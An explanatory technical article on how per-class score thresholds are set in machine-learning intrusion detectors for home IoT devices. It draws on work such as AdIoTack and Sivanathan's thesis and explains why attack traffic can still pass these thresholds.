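# Score thresholds in machine-learning intrusion detection and how attacks get past them

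## How can a classifier's score reveal an intrusion?

An intrusion detection system is software that monitors a computer or network for signs of an attack and alerts an administrator when it finds them. Network-based systems examine the traffic passing a point such as a router. Host-based systems run on a single machine and examine its logs, running programs and files. Scarfone and Mell (2007) set out the principles of intrusion detection for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)*. NIST circulated a draft revision in 2012 but later retired it, so the 2007 text is still the final version.

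The simplest of these systems compare activity with signatures, which are patterns found in known attacks. Scarfone and Mell give the example of an e-mail attachment called "freepics.exe", a filename used by a known piece of malware. If the attacker renames the file "freepics2.exe", the signature no longer matches. Anomaly-based systems instead model normal behaviour and raise an alarm when activity departs from it. They can in principle catch an attack that nobody has seen before, but they can also raise an alarm at something new and harmless.

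An alarm about harmless activity is a false positive, and an attack that raises no alarm is a false negative. Scarfone and Mell write that no system can eliminate both, and that reducing one usually increases the other. Many organisations choose to miss fewer attacks, so their analysts spend more time on false alarms. Even a low false positive rate (the share of normal inputs that raise an alarm) can produce many false alarms, because normal inputs are so numerous. If a system checks nine devices once a minute, it handles 12,960 inputs a day, and a false positive rate of 1% would mean about 130 false alarms.

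### From sorting devices to detecting attacks

Anomaly detection had a poor record in office networks. Sivanathan (2019), in *IoT Behavioral Monitoring via Network Traffic Analysis*, a doctoral thesis at the University of New South Wales, lists some reasons: legitimate traffic on such networks varies a great deal, reliably labelled training data is hard to get, and both false alarms and missed attacks have serious consequences. Anomaly detection is more promising for household devices, because a device such as a smart plug or a light bulb repeats a few functions, usually with the same few servers. Signatures suit these devices badly. Connected devices differ so much that someone would have to keep writing signatures for each new type, whereas most office computers run one of a handful of operating systems.

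The main case here is a small home network of this kind, which Pashamokhtari, Batista and Habibi Gharakheili (2022) monitored in *AdIoTack*. They tracked nine consumer devices, including a voice assistant, a motion sensor, two light bulbs and two cameras. Every minute, their system recorded sixteen numbers for each device, the packet count and byte count of eight kinds of traffic, such as name lookups, clock synchronisation and data going out to the internet. They collected 954,384 of these records from normal traffic between February and May 2020, trained classifiers on the earlier part and kept the later part for testing.

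The classifier learns to name the type of device that produced a given set of sixteen numbers, and nothing in that training concerns attacks. Its answer for an input *x* is the predicted label, written pred(*x*). For a network operator who already knows which device is which, the useful output is the classification score, a number from 0 to 1 that the classifier attaches to its label.

The way a score is computed depends on the kind of classifier. A decision tree is a branching series of tests on the input ("is this count above 50?"), and each branch ends in a leaf that carries a label. A random forest is a collection of many such trees, each built from a different sample of the training data. Each tree votes for one label. The forest predicts the label with the most votes, and that label's share of the votes is the score. If 95% of the trees vote for "voice assistant", the forest predicts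 that label with a score of 0.95.

A neural network has no trees to count. It computes one raw number *z* for each class, and a function called softmax turns these numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. The score is the largest share:

$$\operatorname{score}(x) = \max_k \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

With three classes and raw numbers of 1, 0 and 0, the score is about 0.58. If the first number rises to 3, the score rises to about 0.91. The exponential makes the score increase quickly once one class is ahead, which is one reason not to read 0.91 as a 91% chance of being right.

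To turn the classifier into a detector, the operator adds a limit for each type of device. This class threshold, T_d for device type *d*, is the lowest score at which the system accepts an input as normal behaviour of *d*. It differs from type to type because some devices are easier to recognise than others, and the operator derives it from the scores of normal traffic. The rule is then:

$$\text{accept } x \text{ from device } d \text{ if } \operatorname{pred}(x) = d \text{ and } \operatorname{score}(x) \ge T_d; \text{ otherwise raise an alarm.}$$

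Pashamokhtari and colleagues explain why an attack should lower a random forest's score. The attack pushes some of the sixteen numbers far outside their usual range and leaves others alone. The score drops because trees that test the disturbed numbers start to vote for other devices, while trees that rely on the undisturbed ones still vote for the right device.

### What the rule catches and what it lets through

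Attack traffic can meet this rule in three ways, and Sivanathan recorded all three on real devices, using a random forest trained on normal traffic. (He calls the score "confidence".)

During an attack, the classifier may predict the wrong label. In two ten-minute attacks that bounced traffic off a smart switch, it classified the switch as a camera, with a score below 0.70. It returned to the correct label when the attack ended. A wrong label raises an alarm whatever the score, because pred(*x*) no longer equals *d*.

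An attack may also lower the score while the label stays correct. When a voice assistant was flooded with packets, the classifier kept labeling it correctly, but the score quickly fell below 0.80 and stayed there. A system that checked only labels would have missed this attack. The class threshold is meant to catch such attacks.

An attack can also leave the label correct and the score high, so that the system accepts the traffic. This happened with a low-intensity attack on a light bulb, which only a second classifier revealed. Sivanathan had trained that classifier to tell whether the bulb was starting up, in use or idle. It classified the bulb as "in use" for the whole attack, which is unusual because switching a bulb on or off takes only a moment, and its score fell to about 0.5.

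The central problem of score thresholds, and the subject of what follows, is that attack traffic can get the expected label with a high score. The attack on the light bulb got past the first classifier because it was too faint, not because anyone had shaped the traffic to fool it. An attacker can also cause this deliberately, by changing malicious input at run time so that a trained detector accepts it. This is called evasion, and it is label-keeping evasion when the input keeps the label the detector expects and scores above the threshold. Pashamokhtari and colleagues built AdIoTack to test how vulnerable their own detector was to label-keeping evasion.

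### Why operators like the approach

This approach is attractive because the operator needs no examples of attacks, only a record of the devices behaving normally, which they can collect by leaving the devices plugged in for some weeks. Routers can easily count packets and bytes, even when the traffic is encrypted. The classifier can also serve as an inventory, which is useful because many organisations do not know what is connected to their networks.

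Sivanathan's measurements also suggested that the score helps distinguish correct labels from wrong ones. In an earlier chapter of the thesis, a classifier for 28 devices gave correct labels an average score of 0.997 and wrong labels an average of 0.54. No wrong label scored above 0.80, and only 0.37% of correct labels scored below it. When he attacked a camera that normally scored 1.00, the classifier mislabelled it and the score fell below 0.50. These results are encouraging but limited evidence about attacks. The gap between correct and wrong labels was measured on ordinary traffic, and the attack test in that chapter covered one camera and, by Sivanathan's account, only one type of attack.

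An alarm shows only that behaviour has changed. Sivanathan later monitored a dozen devices for months with a different detector, based on clustering, and traced some of its alarms by hand. The detector had flagged a smart speaker because one of its maker's servers was down. A security camera had come back online after an apparent firmware update, sending the same packets at a different rate, and the detector flagged it for weeks until he retrained the camera's model on two weeks of the new traffic. A score threshold can raise similar alarms, since it also compares current behaviour with past behaviour.

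### Where the idea came from

Using a classifier's own score as a warning sign owes much to research on image and text classifiers. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed treating a low "maximum softmax probability", the largest softmax share, as a sign that the network had either made a mistake or met an out-of-distribution input, meaning one unlike anything in its training data. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits Hendrycks and Gimpel with coining "out-of-distribution detection" and describes their method as a baseline that was still not trivial to beat.

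Hendrycks and Gimpel measured how often a randomly chosen familiar input scores higher than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one, where guessing would give 50%. The figure was 95% for a network trained on small photographs of ten kinds of object and tested against pictures of landscapes and interiors. Yet a network trained on handwritten digits gave random noise an average score of 91%. Real digits still tended to score higher than the noise (in 90% of comparisons), so a threshold could separate most of it, but only if set very high. They concluded that the score is misleading as a measure of confidence but useful as a ranking. *Igeood* (2022), a later paper on the same detection problem, describes softmax outputs as typically "spiky", with most of the weight on one class, and considers this a limitation of the method.

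The ranking got worse as the unfamiliar inputs became more like the familiar ones. A network that Hendrycks and Gimpel had trained to tag parts of speech in newspaper text separated newspaper words from words in tweets 80% of the time, but from words in blog posts, whose style is closer to a newspaper's, 61% of the time. None of these inputs was designed to deceive a classifier. Hendrycks and Gimpel left inputs of that kind to a separate paper.

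Meidan, Ochoa and colleagues (2017), in *Detection of Unauthorized IoT Devices Using Machine Learning Techniques*, applied a score threshold to connected devices. They wanted a company that allows only certain types of device on its network to be able to notice any other. They recorded traffic from 17 devices of nine types in two laboratories in different countries, and trained a random forest of 500 trees on single connections, whereas AdIoTack uses minutes of traffic. The system accepted a device if any allowed type, no matter which, scored above a limit, and otherwise declared it "unknown". They used the same limit for all types and tuned it on data kept out of training.

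To test this, they ran nine experiments, each time leaving one type off the list and out of the training data. Judging by single connections, the system recognised the missing type as unknown in 94% of cases on average and named the listed types correctly in 97%. When they took a majority vote over 20 connections in a row and tested on fresh data, the figures rose to 96% and 99%. Televisions and watches were the hardest to recognise as unknown, at 84% each. With 110 connections in a row, the system caught every unlisted type.

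Those unlisted devices were not disguised as listed ones. Meidan and colleagues did consider an attacker who uses such a disguise. Early in the paper they call these attacks "practically unattainable", but in their fuller discussion they accept that disguise is possible in principle and leave the practical question to future work. They have fair reasons for doubt, since the disguised device would have to get the right replies from another manufacturer's servers, for instance, and might have to fit a video stream into the traffic of a thermostat. These obstacles don't apply to a listed device that an attacker has taken over or is bouncing traffic off, because it already communicates with its own manufacturer's servers and behaves normally most of the time. Sivanathan's tests and AdIoTack both involve this situation, where the threshold has to detect a change in a familiar device.

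### Scores, distances and reconstruction errors

Many anomaly detectors compare a different number with a limit. Some use an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an input and then tries to rebuild it. An autoencoder trained only on normal data rebuilds normal inputs well, so the detector raises an alarm when the difference between an input and its copy (the reconstruction error) exceeds the limit. Hendrycks and Gimpel tried a related method in the same paper. They gave an ordinary classifier an extra part that rebuilds the input, and this beat their softmax baseline on some tasks but not all.

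Other detectors record where the normal data of a class lies and raise an alarm when an input is too far from it. A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance, which counts a deviation as larger if normal data varies little in that direction. *Image-based Novel Fault Detection with Deep Learning Classifiers using Hierarchical Labels* (2024) treats a detector of this kind and the maximum softmax probability as separate baselines for the same task.

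A classification score measures how clearly the input resembles class *d* more than the other known classes. Every tree has to vote for some known device, and the softmax shares have to add up to 1 over the known classes, so the classifier cannot answer "none of these". An input can therefore be far from all the training data and still be much more like *d* than like any other class. A distance detector would raise an alarm for such an input, but a score threshold would not.

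Sivanathan compared two models on a week of traffic from one camera, which included 380 minutes of attacks. A random forest trained to tell ten devices apart rejected 34.6% of the attack minutes, while a clustering model trained only on the camera's normal traffic rejected 92.6%. The clustering model was somewhat worse on harmless traffic, accepting 94.7% of it against the forest's 98.0%. According to Sivanathan, a model of one device responds to a change in any of the device's measurements, whereas a classifier responds only to changes in measurements that help tell the devices apart.

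## How is the threshold for each class set?

An operator has to choose the threshold T_d without having seen an attack. Normal traffic shows how low a device's score drops when nothing is wrong, but not how high an attack would score. The usual rules therefore set T_d to aim for a chosen false positive rate, and the operator learns how many attacks the detector misses only by testing it.

### Why one limit for all devices fails

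Pashamokhtari and colleagues set each class threshold one standard deviation below the average score that the device received on normal training traffic. The standard deviation measures how widely the scores spread around the average. They published both figures for each of their nine devices, and the thresholds in this table are calculated from them. The last column gives the votes a device would need in a forest of 100 trees.

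| Device | Average score | Standard deviation | Threshold | Votes needed out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung camera | 1.00 | 0.002 | 0.998 | 100 |
| Hue bulb | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 98 |
| Belkin motion sensor | 0.96 | 0.06 | 0.90 | 90 |
| Amazon Echo (voice assistant) | 0.94 | 0.10 | 0.84 | 84 |
| TP-Link switch | 0.86 | 0.10 | 0.76 | 76 |
| Chromecast (video streamer) | 0.90 | 0.16 | 0.74 | 74 |
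| Netatmo camera | 0.88 | 0.14 | 0.74 | 74 |
| Belkin switch | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.68 | 68 |
| LiFX bulb | 0.72 | 0.15 | 0.57 | 57 |

The threshold is 98 votes for the Hue light bulb but only 57 for the LiFX bulb, so 43 trees can vote for other devices without causing an alarm for the LiFX. In an ordinary minute, about 28 trees do.

Any single threshold would be wrong for several devices. At 0.90, the average normal minute of the LiFX bulb, the Netatmo camera and both switches would raise an alarm. A threshold of 0.57 would suit the LiFX bulb, but an attack could then lower the Samsung camera's score by 40 votes without raising an alarm, although that camera hardly ever loses a vote in normal use. Meidan and colleagues used a single threshold for a simpler task, deciding whether a device was on the list at all.

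### Standard deviations below the average

The general form of the AdIoTack rule is

$$T_d = \mu_d - k\,\sigma_d$$

where μ_d and σ_d are the average and standard deviation of the normal scores of device *d*, and *k* is a number that the operator chooses. AdIoTack uses *k* = 1.

The false positive rate that follows depends on the shape of the scores. If they followed the bell-shaped normal curve, about 16% of normal minutes would fall below the threshold at *k* = 1, 2.3% at *k* = 2 and 0.13% at *k* = 3. Without any assumption about shape, the one-sided Chebyshev inequality still puts a ceiling on the share:

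$$P(\text{score} \le \mu_d - k\,\sigma_d) \le \frac{1}{1+k^2}$$

The ceiling is 50% at *k* = 1, which is a weak guarantee. It drops to 20% at *k* = 2 and 10% at *k* = 3.

A device with two modes can come close to the ceiling. Suppose a smart plug scores 1.00 when idle and 0.60 in use, and is in use 45% of the time. Its average is 0.82 and its standard deviation about 0.20, so the threshold is 0.62 and every minute of use raises an alarm. If the plug's scores in each mode stay the same but it is in use 60% of the time, the threshold drops to about 0.56 and no minute of use raises an alarm.

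Forest scores cannot follow a normal curve closely because no score exceeds 1. A normal curve with the Chromecast's average and standard deviation would put the scores for more than a quarter of its minutes above 1.

Many detectors nevertheless use the rule, and some papers state the assumption behind it. In *LIGHT-HIDS*, Gungor, Kale and colleagues (2025) used *k* = 2 for a host-based detector that examines system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system. Their score rises as behaviour becomes more abnormal, so they set the limit two standard deviations above the average score of normal sequences. They write that this relies on the scores of normal sequences approximately following a Gaussian (bell-shaped) curve, in which case about 2.3% of those sequences exceed the limit. Without that assumption, the share is only guaranteed to be at most 20%.

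A larger *k* means fewer false alarms but a lower threshold. At *k* = 3, the LiFX bulb's threshold would be 0.27, so a minute of traffic could pass with 27 votes out of 100 as long as no other device received more. ThreaTrace, a detector that classifies programs and files on a computer, instead sets its threshold on the ratio between the scores of the best and second-best classes.

### Measuring the spread from 1

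*DOC* (Shu, Xu and Liu, 2017) fits a normal curve differently. Its classifier sorts documents into known topics and has to reject documents on topics that were not in its training data. The last layer gives each topic a separate probability between 0 and 1, so the probabilities need not add up to 1 and can all be low.

For each topic, they take the probabilities *p_j* that the classifier gives to the *n* training documents on that topic. A perfect classifier would give 1 every time. They treat the actual values as the lower half of a normal curve centred on 1, and they create the missing upper half by reflecting each *p_j* to 2 − *p_j*. The standard deviation around 1, and the threshold, are then

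$$\sigma_d = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j}(1-p_j)^2}, \qquad T_d = \max(0.5,\; 1 - 3\sigma_d)$$

If the half-curve fits, 0.27% of a topic's own documents fall below 1 − 3σ_d. Even if it doesn't fit, at most one ninth (11%) do. Neither figure applies when the threshold is set to its minimum of 0.5, because 0.5 is then higher than 1 − 3σ_d.

The fitted thresholds helped most when the majority of test documents were on unknown topics. Shu and colleagues measured performance with macro-F1. This metric gives each topic a score that combines the share of its documents found with the share of assignments to it that were correct, then averages the scores over topics. With 5 of 20 newsgroup topics known, the fitted thresholds scored 82.3 and a fixed threshold of 0.5 scored 75.9. With 15 of the 20 known, the fixed threshold scored slightly higher, 87.4 against 86.2. The fitted thresholds had rejected more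 documents on known topics, which in an intrusion detector would be false alarms. A later comparison, *Open-world Learning and Application to Product Classification* (2018), also found that the fitted limit improves rejection significantly but may worsen performance on the known classes.

The rule suits classifiers that give the right class a probability near 1, and works less well for a forest that divides its votes among similar devices. Applied to AdIoTack's published averages, it would give about half of the nine devices, including the LiFX bulb and the Chromecast, the minimum threshold of 0.5.

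### Quantiles of normal scores

A quantile rule assumes no curve. The operator sorts the normal scores of device *d* and places T_d so that a chosen share α of them lies below it:

$$T_d = \text{the } \alpha\text{-quantile of the normal scores of } d$$

With α = 5%, the false positive rate should be about 5% if future normal scores resemble those in the sample. The smart plug with two normal behaviors needs no special treatment, because if more than 5% of its normal minutes score 0.60, the threshold is at or below 0.60 and those minutes pass.

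In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) used such a rule in a detector for manipulated images. A second neural network checks the label chosen by an image classifier, and the detector rejects the image if the second network gives that label too low a probability. The researchers held back 15% of the training images as calibration data, which is normal data used only to set thresholds. The threshold for each class rejects the 5% of its calibration images whose labels got the lowest probabilities from the second network. On unmanipulated test images from three collections, the false positive rates averaged 5.1%, 5.3% and 5.6%, close to the 5% target.

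Liao's master's thesis at the Politecnico di Milano, *Methodologies to Enhance anomaly-based Network Intrusion Detection*, used recorded network attacks to compare three threshold rules for Kitsune, a set of autoencoders whose score is a reconstruction error. In its simplest form, Kitsune sets the threshold at the largest error seen in training, multiplied by a sensitivity factor, so a single odd packet in the training data can determine the threshold. Liao replaced this rule with a percentile, an average plus *k* standard deviations, or a median plus *k* times the median absolute deviation (the typical distance of a score from the median).

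Liao found that the percentile rule was the most consistent across the recordings. The standard-deviation rule was less stable but sometimes did better when attacks were extremely rare. Each rule also has its own setting, the percentile or *k*, so part of any difference in their results comes from how that setting was chosen.

For some devices in AdIoTack, the median rule would raise an alarm whenever even one tree voted for another class. If a camera scores exactly 1.00 in more than half of its normal minutes, the median is 1.00 and the median absolute deviation is zero, so the threshold is 1.00 for any *k*.

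Liao also describes supervised rules, which choose the threshold that best separates normal traffic from labelled attacks. These rules can be more reliable, but an operator who has recorded only normal behaviour cannot use them. A threshold tuned to past attacks also might not suit new ones.

### The split-conformal rule

Split-conformal prediction is a statistical method that corrects the quantile for the size of the sample. It turns the expected false positive rate into a guarantee that holds for scores of any shape. The operator takes *n* calibration inputs for device *d*, computes *a* = 1 − score for each, and sorts these values from smallest to largest. The threshold comes from the value at rank *r*:

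$$r = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil, \qquad T_d = 1 - a_{(r)}$$

The brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up. With 99 calibration inputs and α = 5%, the rank is 95, so the operator uses the 95th smallest value of 1 − score.

The guarantee follows from counting and holds whatever the distribution of the scores. Adding one new normal input to the 99 calibration inputs makes 100. If nothing distinguishes the new input from the others, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the sorted list. It raises an alarm only if it lands in one of the last five places, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 5% (ties can make it smaller).

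The condition that nothing distinguishes the new input from the calibration inputs is called exchangeability. Household traffic meets it only roughly, because neighbouring minutes resemble each other and next month's traffic may differ from last month's. The guarantee is also an average over all the calibration sets the operator might have drawn, so one particular set can give a rate somewhat above or below α.

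The rule also requires enough calibration inputs that the rank *r* does not exceed *n*. The minimum is 19 for α = 5%, 99 for α = 1% and 999 for α = 0.1%. With fewer, the only limit that meets the guarantee is one that accepts every input.

### Why training scores are too high

AdIoTack computes its averages and standard deviations from the same data that trained the forest. A classifier usually scores its training data higher than new data because it was fitted to it.

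A random forest tends to give higher scores to records it was trained on. Each tree trains on a random sample drawn with replacement, and a given record ends up in the samples of about 63% of the trees. If the trees are deep enough to memorise their samples, those trees almost always vote for the right device. In a forest of 100 trees, a record that would get 70 votes as new data therefore gets about 89 as training data: 63 from the trees that trained on it, and 70% of the remaining 37.

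A threshold learned from inflated scores is too high for ordinary traffic and causes extra alarms. Shallower trees memorise less of the training data. Some of the forests that Pashamokhtari and colleagues tested were ten levels deep. Each tree in them has at most 1,024 leaves for 668,415 training records, so inflation is probably modest. An operator can avoid the problem by setting thresholds on calibration data, or by scoring each training record only with the trees that were not trained on it.

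### Thresholds tested on 26 devices

*Managing Networked IoT Assets Using Practical and Scalable Traffic Inference* (Pashamokhtari, 2023), the doctoral thesis that also contains AdIoTack, provides evidence on how such thresholds perform on later data. Its fourth chapter considers an internet provider that wants to know which devices a household owns but sees only summaries of connections leaving the home router. Pashamokhtari trained a forest of 100 trees on 1.66 million such records from 26 devices in a Japanese laboratory, and discarded predictions whose score did not fit the class. It was better to discard too many predictions than too few, because a wrong one might lead the provider to warn a customer about a device they do not own.

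Pashamokhtari tried two class-specific rules, both based on the scores of correct predictions on the training data. The first accepted any score at or above the class average. The second accepted only scores within one standard deviation of that average, so it could also reject a score for being unusually high.

| Rule | Wrong predictions discarded | Correct predictions discarded |
|---|---|---|
| At or above the class average | 99% | 15% |
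| Within one standard deviation of it | 72% | 10% |

These results are for the training data, and the last column is calculated from the published counts. They show that the scores were far from normally distributed. In a normal distribution, half of the correct predictions would have scored below the average and 32% would have fallen outside the band. Most scores must have been clustered near the top, while a minority of low scores lowered the average.

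Pashamokhtari chose the stricter rule and applied it to records from the following six weeks. Average accuracy across the 26 device types rose from 82% without thresholds to 96% with them, and only 1% of the accepted predictions were wrong. But the rule discarded 26% of correct predictions, up from 15% in training. The provider could tolerate this because most devices open many connections a day and one good record is enough to identify a device, but in an intrusion detector each discarded correct prediction would have been a false alarm.

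The losses were also uneven. The thresholds discarded 99% of clock-synchronisation connections. Nearly all of these were exactly 76 bytes long whichever device sent them, so the forest had little information for telling the devices apart and gave this normal traffic low scores.

### Classes with few examples

Devices differ greatly in how much traffic they produce for learning a threshold. In the Japanese laboratory, a television and a smart speaker each produced more than 100,000 connections in three months. The Nokia Body, a smart scale, produced only 111 because it was active only when somebody used it. To guarantee a false positive rate of 1% with the split-conformal rule, an operator would need 99 of those connections for calibration, leaving 12 for training.

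Small samples also make the actual false positive rate unpredictable. With 20 calibration inputs and α = 5%, the split-conformal threshold is the lowest of the 20 scores. The false positive rate averages just under 5% over many such samples, but about one sample in eight gives a rate above 10%. With 1,000 inputs, the rate will nearly always lie between 3.5% and 6.5%. These figures assume independent inputs, and a thousand consecutive minutes from one weekend give the operator less information than a thousand minutes scattered over a season.

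If fewer than 20 calibration images receive a given label, Vashagh and Razavi-Far's detector uses a threshold computed from all classes together. This avoids relying on a handful of scores, but it brings back the weakness of using one threshold for every class. A rare device that normally scores like the LiFX bulb would raise alarms constantly, and one that scores like the Samsung camera would get a threshold far looser than it needs. A shared threshold is easiest to justify when the classes have similar scores.

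### When devices change

A threshold reflects the traffic in the weeks when the operator recorded it. Pashamokhtari lists several reasons why traffic changes, including software updates, new settings and changes in how people use a device. In the laboratory data, people interacted with the devices at least twice a week until March, but in April the devices ran on their own because of the COVID-19 outbreak. Some of the rise in discarded predictions from 15% to 26% may come from such changes and some from the inflated scores of training data, but the published results do not separate the two.

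Pashamokhtari tracked individual devices over time by comparing the number of records that passed a device's threshold each day with the number expected from training. This gives a "trust" value that is close to 1 when the two agree. For an Amazon Echo Show, a voice assistant with a screen, trust averaged 0.94 until 11 April 2020 and then stayed around 0.61 for the rest of the month. The device was opening about as many connections as before, but some measures of incoming data had dropped by about 80%, and 40% fewer records than expected passed the threshold. Pashamokhtari attributes such lasting drops to probable firmware upgrades. A detector with fixed thresholds would have kept raising alarms about the device until somebody retrained it.

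A change in a device's traffic can also cause errors that no choice of T_d would prevent, because the label itself is wrong. One smart plug began to send packets at different intervals and in different numbers, which made some of its connections resemble those of an outdoor camera. The forest then labelled most of the plug's records as the camera's, with fairly high scores. For the internet provider, this was a misidentification. A home detector that knows which device is the plug would have raised a false alarm.

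Retraining updates the thresholds, but if an attack caused the change, retraining would teach the classifier to accept the attack as normal, so the operator has to rule that out first. Pashamokhtari suggests that a provider might retrain after verifying that a change is legitimate. Verifying this takes time for each device, and the alarms continue in the meantime. Thresholds also may not carry over from one home to another. In a later chapter of the thesis, on traffic from 12 homes, models trained in one home performed worse on data from others.

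### How many false alarms does AdIoTack raise?

AdIoTack's false positive rate is uncertain by a factor of 100. In the preprint, Pashamokhtari and colleagues report a rate of 9% for their random forest on later normal traffic. After modifying the forest to resist attacks, they report a rate of 0.09% and say it is exactly the same as the original model's. The journal version and chapter 6 of the thesis repeat both figures.

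At 9%, an operator would get about 1,170 false alarms from the day's 12,960 checks, or one every 74 seconds. At 0.09%, there would be about 12, or one every two hours.

The published averages make a rate of 9% much more believable than 0.09%. The Chromecast, for example, had an average score of 0.90 and a threshold of 0.74. If all its training scores had been between 0.74 and 1.00, their standard deviation could not have exceeded √(0.16 × 0.10), or about 0.13. It was 0.16, so some scores must have been below the threshold. Even allowing for rounding, these made up at least 1% of the Chromecast's minutes. The same calculation for all nine devices, counted equally, gives an overall rate of at least 0.27%, which is three times 0.09%. That minimum is for the data used to set the thresholds, and scores on later traffic are usually lower.

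The 26-device data support the same conclusion, since a band of one standard deviation around the average discarded 10% of correct predictions, which is close to 9%. The second figure is most likely a slip in notation, because 9% written as a proportion is 0.09. None of the three texts confirms this, however, and a very uneven mix of devices in the test data could in principle produce a low rate.

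The forest also mislabelled 4% of normal test traffic, which would raise more alarms. The published false positive rates appear to leave these cases out, since another tree-based classifier in the same comparison has an accuracy of 91% and a false positive rate of 0.1%. Even if 0.09% were the right figure for low scores, wrong labels alone would cause about 520 false alarms a day. If 9% is right, the total is between 9% and 13%, depending on how many mislabelled minutes the 9% already includes.

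Because attacks are rare, false alarms can far outnumber real ones. Suppose that one device suffers a single ten-minute attack each day and the detector catches all ten minutes. At a false positive rate of 9%, fewer than 1% of the day's alarms are real, compared with nearly half at 0.09%. Liao found the same problem with recorded attacks. The percentile and median rules caught a large share of the attack traffic but could do poorly when attacks were rare.

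An operator might reduce the number of false alarms by waiting for several low scores in a row. If false alarms were independent, requiring three consecutive ones would cut a rate of 9% to about 0.07%. But low scores tend to come in runs, such as when somebody spends an evening using a device that is usually idle, so the real reduction would be smaller. The detector would also miss any attack that lasted less than three minutes. The operator could instead lower the thresholds. At *k* = 2, the Belkin switch would need 50 votes out of 100 instead of 68, which would reduce false alarms but also let an attacker lose 18 more votes without being detected.

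## Why can malicious behaviour score above the threshold?

A carefully set T_d controls the number of false alarms, but it does not make attacks score low. Malicious behaviour can score above the threshold because of how classifiers compute scores, the choice of measurements, or the attack itself.

### The score compares the known classes with one another

Suppose a neural network is trained to recognise three devices, one of them a camera. It gives each device a raw number, which is higher the better the input fits that device. An ordinary minute of data from the camera fits the camera well and the other two devices less well. A very strange minute fits all three badly, but it fits the other two even worse than the camera.

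| Input | Camera | Speaker | Light bulb | Score for "camera" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary minute from the camera | 10 | 2 | 2 | 0.999 |
| Minute unlike any of the devices | −20 | −28 | −28 | 0.999 |

The two scores are identical because softmax depends only on the differences between the raw numbers. Adding the same amount *c* to all of them changes nothing:

$$\frac{e^{z_k+c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j+c}} = \frac{e^{c}\,e^{z_k}}{e^{c}\sum_j e^{z_j}} = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

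The drop from 10 to −20 is the only sign that something is wrong, and softmax cancels it out. The score only shows how well the input fits one known class compared with the others, but detecting an intrusion also requires evidence about whether the input fits any of them.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that this mismatch has no simple fix. In their example, a classifier trained on cats and dogs may confidently label an aeroplane as one of the two if the picture contains a feature that separates cats from dogs. They tested 14 image classifiers with thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images (a false positive rate of 5%). On average, these thresholds also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar images. One group of unfamiliar images, photographs of striped textures, had scores indistinguishable from those of familiar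 images.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that the largest softmax share remains one of the best-performing methods on standard tests. It ranks many unfamiliar inputs correctly, as Hendrycks and Gimpel found, but the ranking depends on which features each input shares with the known classes.

The same weakness appears in network traffic. Sharma, Saini and Behl (2026), in *The Split Protocol Decides the Result*, trained a neural network to recognise applications from encrypted connections, then tested it on connections from applications it had never seen. A softmax threshold accepted 61% of these connections, while a rule based on distance from the known classes accepted 34%, with both accepting the same share of known traffic. They also found that the better a network separated the known classes, the worse it rejected unknown ones (a correlation of −0.88). Making a classifier more accurate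 at naming devices may therefore make its threshold worse at catching intrusions.

### Features without an upper limit

Decision trees have their own weakness. An invented tree might tell three devices apart with two checks. If a device sent 40 packets or fewer in the past minute, the tree votes "light bulb". If it sent more, the tree checks how many name lookups it made, and votes "voice assistant" for more than three and "camera" otherwise.

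| Packets sent | Name lookups | Clock-synchronisation packets | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 0 | Camera |
| 50,000 | 1 | 0 | Camera |
| 50 | 1 | 50,000 | Camera |
| 30 | 1 | 0 | Light bulb |

When the number of packets rises from 50 to 50,000, the input still reaches the same leaf and the tree still votes "camera". If the other trees' votes also stay the same, a score of 0.95 does not change. Pashamokhtari and colleagues call such a quantity an unbounded feature for that leaf, because it can grow without limit and the input will still reach the leaf.

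A feature can be unbounded in two ways. The path to the "camera" leaf checks the number of packets only against a lower limit of 40, so a fall to 30 changes the vote but a rise never does. The same path never checks clock-synchronisation packets, so no change in their number affects the vote. A repair that added upper limits only to features that a path already checks would therefore leave the clock-synchronisation packets unlimited.

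A tree needs an upper limit on a feature only if that limit helps tell devices apart. If the camera is the busiest device in the home, "more than 40 packets" is enough to identify it. Standard training methods also place each limit between two values that occur in the training data, so no tree can have a limit above the largest value recorded. Once a feature exceeds every limit the trees place on it, raising it further cannot change any vote, so the score, whether high or low, stays the same however large the flood becomes.

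Dey, LeVine and colleagues (2022), in *Deep discriminative to kernel generative modeling*, give the general form of this argument. A forest divides the space of possible inputs into regions, and its confidence in class *k* within region *r* is a fixed share of the training examples there:

$$P(k \mid x \text{ in region } r) = \frac{N_{rk}}{N_r}$$

Here *N_r* is the number of training examples in the region and *N_rk* is the number of those in class *k*. The regions at the edge of the training data extend outwards without limit. If 98 of the 100 examples in such a region came from the camera, the confidence is 0.98 everywhere in it, even far from all 100 examples.

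An outer region can also contain a mixture of classes, and confidence there is then low. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Measures for Ordinal Classification through Binary Reduction* (2025) gives this as the likely reason that gradient-boosted trees, which are built one after another to correct earlier errors, were more uncertain than neural networks about unfamiliar inputs. The danger is therefore greatest for a device whose normal traffic already lies at the edge, where few other devices have similar traffic.

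### Neural networks far from their training data

A neural network's score can keep rising as an input moves away from the training data. Suppose that, for large inputs, each packet adds 0.02 to the raw number for one device and 0.01 to the number for a second, while the number for a third stays at zero. At 50 packets the raw numbers are 1, 0.5 and 0, and the score is 0.51. At 500 packets they are 10, 5 and 0, and the score is 0.993. At 50,000 packets they are 1,000, 500 and 0, and the score is practically 1.

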